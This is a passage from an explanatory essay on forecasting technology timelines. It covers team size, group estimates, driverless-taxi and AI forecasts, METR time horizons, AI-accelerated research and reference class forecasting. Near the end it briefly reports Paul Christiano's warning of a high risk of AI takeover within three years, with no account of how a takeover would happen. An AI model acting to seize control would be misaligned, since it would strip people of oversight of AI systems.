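A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each person has *n* − 1 colleagues and each link is shared by two people. Ten people have 45 links and twenty have 190. The highway consortium's nineteen-member oversight committee had 171.

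Suppose a team has *n* people who each work 40 hours a week, and each pair has to talk for half an hour a week, which uses one working hour between them. The team then has 40*n* − *n*(*n* − 1)/2 hours a week left for other work.

| People | Links | Hours left for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 40 |

If twenty people need four more years to finish, a planner might expect forty people to need two. In this example, they need three.

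Large teams can reduce the number of communication links by splitting into groups. If forty people work in four groups of ten and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 186 links, compared with 780 if everyone talks to everyone. But someone must then decide early which group builds what and how the parts fit together. That is easy for a well-understood product. When nobody knows yet whether a self-driving car should follow magnets or use cameras, dividing the work too soon commits everyone to a guess.

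People tend to overlook these losses when they forecast. In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) found, in two laboratory experiments and a software company's records, that the more people a team had, the more its members or managers underestimated the labour hours a project would need. The software records are more relevant to technology forecasts, but managers may assign larger teams to projects that are harder in ways the data don't capture.

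If the result holds more widely, rapid growth should make forecasts worse just when a demonstration has attracted the money to hire people. Any date forecast during Sacha Arnoud's tenfold increase in staff would then deserve particular caution.

Separate organisations add further costs, because each has its own managers, rules and interests. The defence economist Keith Hartley suggested that when *n* countries develop a weapon together, the total cost is about √*n* times what one country would have paid alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about 1/√*n* of the cost of a national project. With four partners, the total would double, and each would pay half of what it would have paid alone.

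The rule shows how a collaboration can waste money overall and still cost each partner less than working alone. It is a weak measurement because it generalises from a small number of projects, mainly European military aircraft. Nobody built the national versions for comparison, so their costs are estimates. Partners also choose collaboration for projects that are too expensive to do alone, and these may differ from other projects in many ways. This evidence doesn't justify applying the rule to software or using it to predict a date.

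### Do groups make better estimates?

A group could improve a forecast if its members noticed different obstacles, or worsen it if they encouraged each other. Experiments have found both.

Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) asked people to predict when they would finish joint projects, before and after discussing them as a group. Discussion made the predictions more optimistic, apparently because the groups concentrated on what would help them succeed. Buehler found similar optimism when individuals planned their own work, but here talking to colleagues increased it.

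Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2004) found the opposite with twenty software professionals. Each first estimated the effort for a real project alone, then joined one of five groups of four, which each agreed on an estimate. The group estimates were less optimistic than the individual ones and closer to the effort the project actually took. They were also better than a simple average of the individual estimates, so the discussion itself had improved them.

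The most likely explanation is that the professionals had different backgrounds and reminded each other of activities that one person would have left out. Buehler's groups were planning their own work and had reason to encourage each other. But five groups estimating one project is a very small sample, and the two experiments differed in too many ways for us to be sure which difference mattered.

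This suggests that a consortium could be good at judging difficulty, because it brings together people who know about roads, insurance, electronics and local politics. The American one did discover most of the relevant objections. Officials raised concerns about the cost of dedicated lanes, carmakers and insurers worried about liability, and environmentalists asked about extra traffic. But the consortium, whose job included building enthusiasm, had trouble translating these objections into a later date.

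A small team has the reverse problem. Its engineers may know exactly how often the car fails, as Tesla's staff seem to have in 2021, but the team may have nobody who knows how long it takes to insure a fleet or persuade a city to allow it.

### Small teams and new ideas

The largest study of team size is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, in which Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far each piece of work displaced what came before it. Among later works, let *i* be the number that cite a paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The paper's disruption score is

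(*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, the score is 0.4. A high score means people treat the work as a new starting point, and a negative one means they mostly cite it together with its references. Small teams had higher scores on average, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it wasn't simply due to unusual people preferring small groups.

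Alexander Petersen and colleagues have since questioned the measure, arguing that longer reference lists lower the score mechanically, because a later paper is then more likely to cite at least one of the references. If large teams write longer lists, part of their low score is an artefact. The score also measures citations, not whether a technology works. It gives some support to the idea that small teams are good at opening up a field, but none to the idea that they can predict when the field will produce a usable product.

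### What an organisation's form tells a forecaster

When nobody knows which approach will work, several small teams are probably better than one consortium, because they can try incompatible designs and little money is lost when most of them fail. A forecaster who sees many capable teams attempting the same demonstration should expect it sooner than the average team's record suggests, as the jump from 7 miles to 132 shows. But this is almost no help in predicting when a product will arrive.

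Consortia are more useful once their members have something to agree on. Cars from different makers can exchange warnings only if they use the same messages, and a digital map is more useful if everyone can read it. PROMETHEUS worked on problems of this kind, and some of its results reached ordinary drivers. But a consortium that must choose a standard for an unfinished technology is likely to choose too early or, like the American consortium, to make no choice.

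The record suggests that expansion works best under a single organisation that can hire thousands of people and buy what it needs from partners without giving each of them a veto. The evidence is thin, because Waymo is the main American example, and Cruise failed despite having similar control of its technology.

So whether a team is a start-up or a consortium shouldn't change a forecast very much. It is more informative to know who funds the team and what happens to people who report bad news. If the body that publishes a date must also win support for the technology, an outsider should treat the date partly as publicity. A review by people with no stake in the programme deserves more weight, and the highway consortium had no such review until its third year.

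A partner's departure is also informative, because the partner has seen internal results and is giving up money it has already spent. Ford's departure in 2022 was good evidence that its managers expected a long and expensive wait. It was weaker evidence about the technology, since Waymo was running driverless taxis in a dozen cities four years later.

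## What does the self-driving record say about forecasts for AI?

Driverless taxis arrived years later than their promoters predicted, and some people expect human-level AI to be late too. But AI forecasts have a longer record, and their errors have changed direction. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s often named dates decades too early, while most of those who made forecasts between 2022 and 2025 underestimated progress.

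### Early forecasts, 1957 to 1973

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI, traced many old predictions to their sources, and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, so the signed error was +30 years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than the central date of his 1959 guess.

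Some of the most quoted predictions are less embarrassing in context. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or taken out of context. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But he also expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment, so he may not have meant that machines would replace people everywhere.

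In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. By 2022, nearly three fifths of the forecasts had proved too early, but the rest may still be right. Muehlhauser found that researchers became much more cautious after about 1973. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. These were programs for narrow commercial problems, and some of them succeeded.

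### Recent forecasts, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 10,000. Since the superforecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, a general habit of expecting slow progress can't explain why they underestimated AI.

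In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

Readers can check several of the original forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contains forecasts from 339 experts, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the same panel's later answers. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (Epoch AI) covers 421 people, mostly recruited online. Half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. FrontierMath, in the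 table below, is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Made | Forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics | About 2054 | Sept 2026: −28 years |
| About Jan 2025 | The 421 online recruits | FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
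| About Jan 2025 | The 421 online recruits | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Expert panel | FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 94% by Sept 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Expert panel | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Todd slightly overstates the last miss. He writes that most forecasters expected three hours and that AI reached that in April, but only the public's median was that low. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was still above the best measured model's result in May, with more than seven months to go.

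The misses in the table may also be less independent than they look. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters reasoned the same way, that shared assumption would have made many of their forecasts too low. The 421 online recruits forecast most benchmarks well but overestimated one, a set of real programming problems, predicting 88% when the result was 81%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

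Bold optimists have often been wrong too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. A site that selects loud predictions will find many failures, so these misses don't contradict Todd's finding that leaders' forecasts tended to come true somewhat late.

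### The case for the comparison

In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Lee (2025) wrote that the mood in the AI industry in January 2025 reminded him of self-driving in 2018. Waymo's 2018 order for up to 62,000 minivans had excited him because he believed driverless cars were about to become a large business.

Andrej Karpathy had a faultless ride in a Google self-driving car years before the public could take one, and he gives a technical reason to expect a similar delay with AI. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failure does serious harm, and that this includes serious software. A bug in a bank's or a hospital's software, unlike one in a hobbyist's program, could expose the personal data of millions of people.

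Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving in ten cities, wrote in 2023 that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest. He expected the same throughout machine learning.

### Christiano's case against it

Christiano still thinks that driving is a poor guide to other jobs. Driving is easy most of the time, and a driver's main task is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers can think for an hour, test their code and correct it before anybody uses it. In many jobs, he adds, the exceptional moments are opportunities, and missing one does much less harm than crashing a car.

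Some arithmetic shows how much checking can help. Suppose an AI model writes a correct program half the time, and a test accepts every correct program and 5% of the faulty ones. The user keeps asking for new attempts until one passes. The chance that an accepted program is correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%,

and it takes about two attempts on average. A car can't drive through an intersection twice and keep the better attempt.

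Mathematics is an even more favourable case because one success is enough, whereas a taxi that failed on even 1% of its rides would be useless. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, and a checker reliably rejects bad proofs, the chance of finding a proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

Christiano's other argument relies on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Engineers have found it fairly easy to automate things that people find hard, such as chess, but very hard to automate the seeing and moving that a small child manages. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them very well without noticing the difficulty, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are rather bad at it. Christiano concludes that driving could be at least as hard to automate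 as engineering or science. If so, the delay in robotaxis doesn't imply that automated scientists will take even longer.

Events since 2023 fit Moravec's paradox quite well. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, and two months later Waymo had to stop driving on freeways because of closed lanes. But the public could hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix in 2020, long before AI could do research mathematics, so driving was not harder in every respect. Mathematics is abstract and easy to check, so it is difficult to tell whether AI succeeded at it for the reason Moravec gave or because the answers can be checked.

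### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has produced the best-known measure of what they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. "Horizon" here does not refer to how far ahead a forecast looks.

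The 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). It doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. Even forecasters who expected fast progress underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours at the 80th percentile. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November models could finish tasks of about a working week.

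Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR's usual method fits a curve of roughly this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The two measured horizons imply that *β* is about 0.6. The last two rows below extend the curve to higher success rates. The right-hand column assumes that every horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, which is plausible because Metavert reports that the 50% horizon has stayed a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon.

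| Success rate | Longest task, Claude Opus 4.6 | Years until AI does 12-hour tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 1.2 |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.9 |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 3.9 |

On these assumptions, adding a nine of reliability on a task of fixed length takes about two years. Karpathy is right that there is a large gap between an impressive result and a dependable one, but at the present rate closing it would take years, not decades. The 99% row is only a rough guide, since a few faulty test questions could distort it.

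The measured horizons are uncertain too. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks that long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

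### Benchmarks and useful work

For METR's newest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

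These results help separate Christiano's two arguments. Judging a philosophical argument is as abstract as mathematics, so Moravec's paradox suggests it should be fairly easy to automate. But it is much harder to check than mathematics, and AI does it worse. Easy checking therefore probably explains more of the recent progress than abstractness does. It also lets companies train models by trial and error, because a computer can reward right answers automatically.

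Real work involves a lot of judgement. Human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed one popular programming benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use by their own staff. An extrapolation of METR's chart gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

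The ratio of 133 probably overstates the gap. METR never measured the 26.7-hour horizon, and staff sometimes make requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the table above shows how quickly horizons shrink at high success rates. But METR did measure a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success in May, which is still fifteen times 12 minutes.

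Other measures of usefulness have grown at very different rates. At 129 days per doubling, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. Epoch AI calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.8-fold during 2025, with xAI's revenue included by the end of the year. Murphy and colleagues put the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI at 4.1% in November 2024, and Todd estimates 5.7% for the end of 2025, an increase of about 40%. The 2024 figure is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the true growth could be much larger or even negative.

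### Sceptical predictions from 2025

Sceptics have done worst on mathematics and revenue. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The Millennium Prize solution came fourteen months later. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked a slightly older claim, from November 2024, that Meta was a dying company. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. (That disproves the claim about Meta, but it doesn't show that AI caused the growth.)

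Lee's comparison with 2018 has also been a poor guide to sales. A year and a half after the minivan announcement, Waymo still had no driverless service open to the general public. Over a similar period, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about sixteenfold, from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion in July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of 2026.

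Predictions that the wider economy would change slowly have held so far. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but he also expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. The doubts about judgement also remain after METR's latest tests. Karpathy's October 2025 estimate that AGI was about a decade away is too recent to score.

### Multiplying ten steps

Some sceptics get very small probabilities by listing everything that would have to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which people define in various ways, and they added "transformative" to mark this demanding version. They named ten steps. Five were achievements: the right algorithms, a way for AI to learn faster than people,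 low running costs, cheap robots, and far more chips and electricity. The others were to avoid derailment by regulation, by AI itself, by war, by pandemics and by depressions. In that order, their probabilities multiply to

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.4%.

Such a product is misleading if success at one step makes success at the others more likely. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose that AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, in which case each step has a 90% chance, or a hard one, in which case each has a 30% chance. Every step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all succeed is

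0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%,

nearly thirty times higher. The first success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the chance of the second rises to 75%, the third to 84%, and so on.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They say that each of their probabilities assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, and that some dependencies between steps lower the odds, because successful AI would make war and regulation more likely. That answers the simplest version of the objection. But the same two people chose all ten numbers, so if they were too pessimistic about AI in general, their errors would multiply too. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%. Raising it to 79% would raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 10%.

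Nobody can yet score most of the steps, since 2043 is seventeen years away. The first two look more likely than they did in 2023, at least for mathematics and programming, though the weak results on judgement are a reason not to consider them achieved. If both were certain, the product of all the probabilities would be 1.7%. If running costs were also certain to fall far enough, it would be 10%. It would still be that low partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment.

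Allyn-Feuer cites his 2016 self-driving forecast as evidence of good judgement. He wrote that Level 4 cars would not be commercialised, or close to it, by 2021 because of the long tail of unusual situations, and he counts this as correct. But Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix by October 2020, so he was right only if service in one city doesn't count as commercialisation or close to it.

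### Copies and faster research

A success can spread faster in AI than in self-driving. Once a company has a model that can do a job, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Waymo needs a car for each extra ride at rush hour, as well as depots and permission to operate, and took almost six years to expand from its first public driverless service to fourteen cities. But copying a model doesn't give it judgement it lacks, and every copy has the same faults.

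Unlike robotaxis, AI can also speed up the research that improves it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but METR had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states.

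The effect on dates depends mostly on whether the acceleration grows, holds steady or fades. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles and stays there, the milestone is five years away. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, the milestone is just over two years away. If the acceleration soon fades, it is still nearly ten years away. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

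A shortage of good judgement could stop the compounding. If a fifth of research time goes on decisions that AI can't speed up, the overall speed-up can't exceed fivefold, however fast AI does the rest. Measures of output can hide this limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

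### Current forecasts

Predicted dates for AGI now range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because people define it differently. The table uses Hassabis's date from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) and Legg's from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

| Made | By | Milestone | Date |
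|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Median expert on the panel | AI outperforms a top professional at 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for up to five times the cost | 2050 |
| Spring 2026 | Median superforecaster | The same | 2047 |
| Oct 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Nov 2026 | Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

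The panel's milestone also requires most panellists to agree that AI has reached it, which could take time. The median expert gave only an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Together, these answers imply an even chance of reaching the milestone by about 2057.

Hassabis and Legg know more than most panellists about unreleased models, but they also work for a company that sells AI. Todd found that developments leaders forecast within six months took six to eighteen months, which suggests a rough correction. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a date between 2028 and 2035, though nobody has tested whether that factor applies to longer forecasts.

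In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, automated coding leads to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. If progress continued at 65%, that transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further, not counting any help from AI in research.

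In July 2023 Christiano gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. A takeover is a different milestone, though it would presumably require AI at least that capable. He sounds much more worried about the near future than he did in 2023, but he did not give a probability. Many people would call a 10% chance of a takeover high, and a 10% chance by late 2029 is compatible with his 2023 forecast.

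## Which forecasting methods reduce the error?

Adding three years to every date would have improved most early forecasts of driverless taxis but worsened most of the recent ones about AI. A good method must therefore be able to move a date earlier or later, depending on how similar cases turned out.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a formal way of taking the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) divides it into three steps. First, the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, which must be large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. Next, they measure how far each project overran its estimate and arrange the overruns into a distribution. Last, they decide where the new project belongs in that distribution and adjust its estimate to match.

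In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultants Cowi used cost overruns on 172 completed road projects to advise the British government on how much to add to new estimates. Four fifths of the projects had overrun by 32% or less. Planners who expect a motorway to cost £100 million, and want an 80% chance of staying within budget, should therefore add an "uplift" of 32% and ask for £132 million. An uplift of 15% gives them an even chance.

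This treats the planners' own estimate as no better than those of the earlier planners. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version with five steps, in which the forecaster also makes an intuitive estimate and judges how predictable such projects are. One way to combine the two is

class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where *r* is 0 if intuition is worthless and 1 if it is perfect. Suppose similar machines took ten years on average and a team expects to need four. If *r* is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 10 + 0.3 × (4 − 10), or 8.2 years.

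### Overruns by type of project

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) compares cost overruns for 25 types of project, after removing inflation. These are eight of them.

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
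| Information technology (IT) | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Road | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

The average cost overrun for IT projects is misleading. Most IT projects kept to their budgets, so the 18% with the worst overruns must have overrun by at least 340% on average. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* concludes that the average never stabilizes, because a larger sample tends to include a more extreme overrun. For software, forecasters should use percentiles instead of the average.

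Olympic organisers could use the same data to set different budgets for different purposes. Half of the Games overran by more than 118%, so organisers who want an even chance of staying within budget should add 118% to the estimate. A cautious government should ask whether the Games would still be worthwhile at 273% over, a level that only a fifth exceeded. A manager who wants a tight target could add 72%, but should expect to miss it seven times in ten. Technology companies could likewise publish three dates, but they usually publish one without saying whether it is a tight target, an even-odds estimate or a cautious one.

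These figures are for costs, but technology forecasts are mostly about dates. Nuclear reactors provide some evidence on schedules. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* covers 121 pressurised-water reactors, of which 95% finished late, with a median schedule overrun of 40% and an average of 61%. Boiling-water reactors had a similar average delay of 63%, although their average cost overrun was almost twice as large (179%, compared with 95%). Choosing one class over the other would therefore greatly change a projected budget but have little effect on the projected completion date.

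### Has it made estimates more accurate?

The British Treasury has required adjustments for optimism since 2003. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives standard percentages for departments to add to their estimates when they have no better data. The additions to a project's estimated duration start at 4% for ordinary buildings, 20% for ordinary civil engineering and 54% for equipment and development, a category that includes new software and "leading edge projects".

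Planners can then lower the uplift by reducing specific risks. In *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, a £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million. Its planners spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. This raises the project's cost to £110 million but cuts the uplift to £36 million, so the total falls from £166 million to £146 million. *The Green Book 2026* tells public bodies to base uplifts on their own past errors first, and the Department for Transport's *TAG* workbook supplies curves for transport projects.

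*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the best evidence on results, comparing 107 projects in Britain and the United States. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the rule to 5% after it. Britain beat its target for the share of projects finishing within budget by 12%, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell short of its target by 17%.

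The uplift alone could account for the fall in the overrun to 5%, without anybody estimating or building any better. If projects still cost 38% more than their planners' raw estimates, but the planners have added an uplift of 32%, the overrun against the new budget is 1.38/1.32 − 1, or about 5%. The more accurate budgets still help a government plan its spending. The comparison is also loose, because the 38% came from an older study of large public projects of many kinds, and Park's later projects were in transport.

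Reforms other than reference class forecasting can also help. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) reports that estimates in Hong Kong became more accurate after officials introduced a form of risk analysis in 1993, long before they used reference classes.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results for the method, though many came from one project or from applying it to past projects. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from the method because its estimates were already good. Among 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have prevented some bad dams but also some good ones. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* argues that the method was inaccurate for Denmark's railway Signalling Programme.

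According to Park, Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential against people who understate costs on purpose, while Daniel Kahneman thought it would work if an independent agency did the checking. An independent check seems essential, because a promoter who knows that officials will add 32% can cut the estimate by 24% and end up with the original figure.

### Which class does a new technology belong to?

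*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* acknowledges that reference classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Forecasters can pool related classes, as *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) did with nuclear and mining projects. They can also try several classes and check which conclusions hold across them.

Sergey Brin's five-year forecast for self-driving cars, made in September 2012, could be compared with two reference classes. One is nuclear power stations, which are also complicated machines that have to be very safe. About 5% of the reactors were finished on time, half overran by no more than 40%, and about 80% took no more than twice as long as planned. The other is the inventions that RAND's experts predicted dates for in 1964. Only a third of these (19 of 58) had arrived about half a century later.

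| Driverless rides for the public by | Nuclear projects | RAND's inventions | Equal weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, Brin's date | 5% | at most 33% | at most 19% |
| September 2019 | 50% | at most 33% | at most 42% |
| September 2022 | 80% | at most 33% | at most 57% |

The two reference classes give very different probabilities for 2022, but both give Brin's own date at most a one-in-three chance. A forecaster could have worked that out in 2012 without deciding which class was right. The rides began in October 2020. The nuclear figures are probably too favourable, since a database of overruns leaves out abandoned projects. RAND's list includes inventions that hardly anyone tried to build, so it is probably too harsh.

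### Trends with honest error bars

If a technology already exists and its cost has been falling, the forecaster can extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust the result. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a steady amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

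Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the trend and *n* is the shock. Shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for all later years. If the yearly shocks have variance *K*², and the forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* years, the variance of the forecast error *t* years ahead is roughly

*K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The *t* comes from future shocks. The *t*²/*m* comes from mistakes in estimating the trend, which matter more the further ahead it is extended.

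Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10% a year for ten years, with a yearly standard deviation *K* of 0.15. The central forecast for ten years from now is *e*⁻¹, or 37% of today's cost. With *m* = 10 and *t* = 10, the bracket equals 10 + 100/10 = 20, so the forecast's standard deviation is 0.15 × √20, or 0.67. The cost then has about a two-thirds chance of being between 19% and 72% of today's, and about a 7% chance of not having fallen at all.

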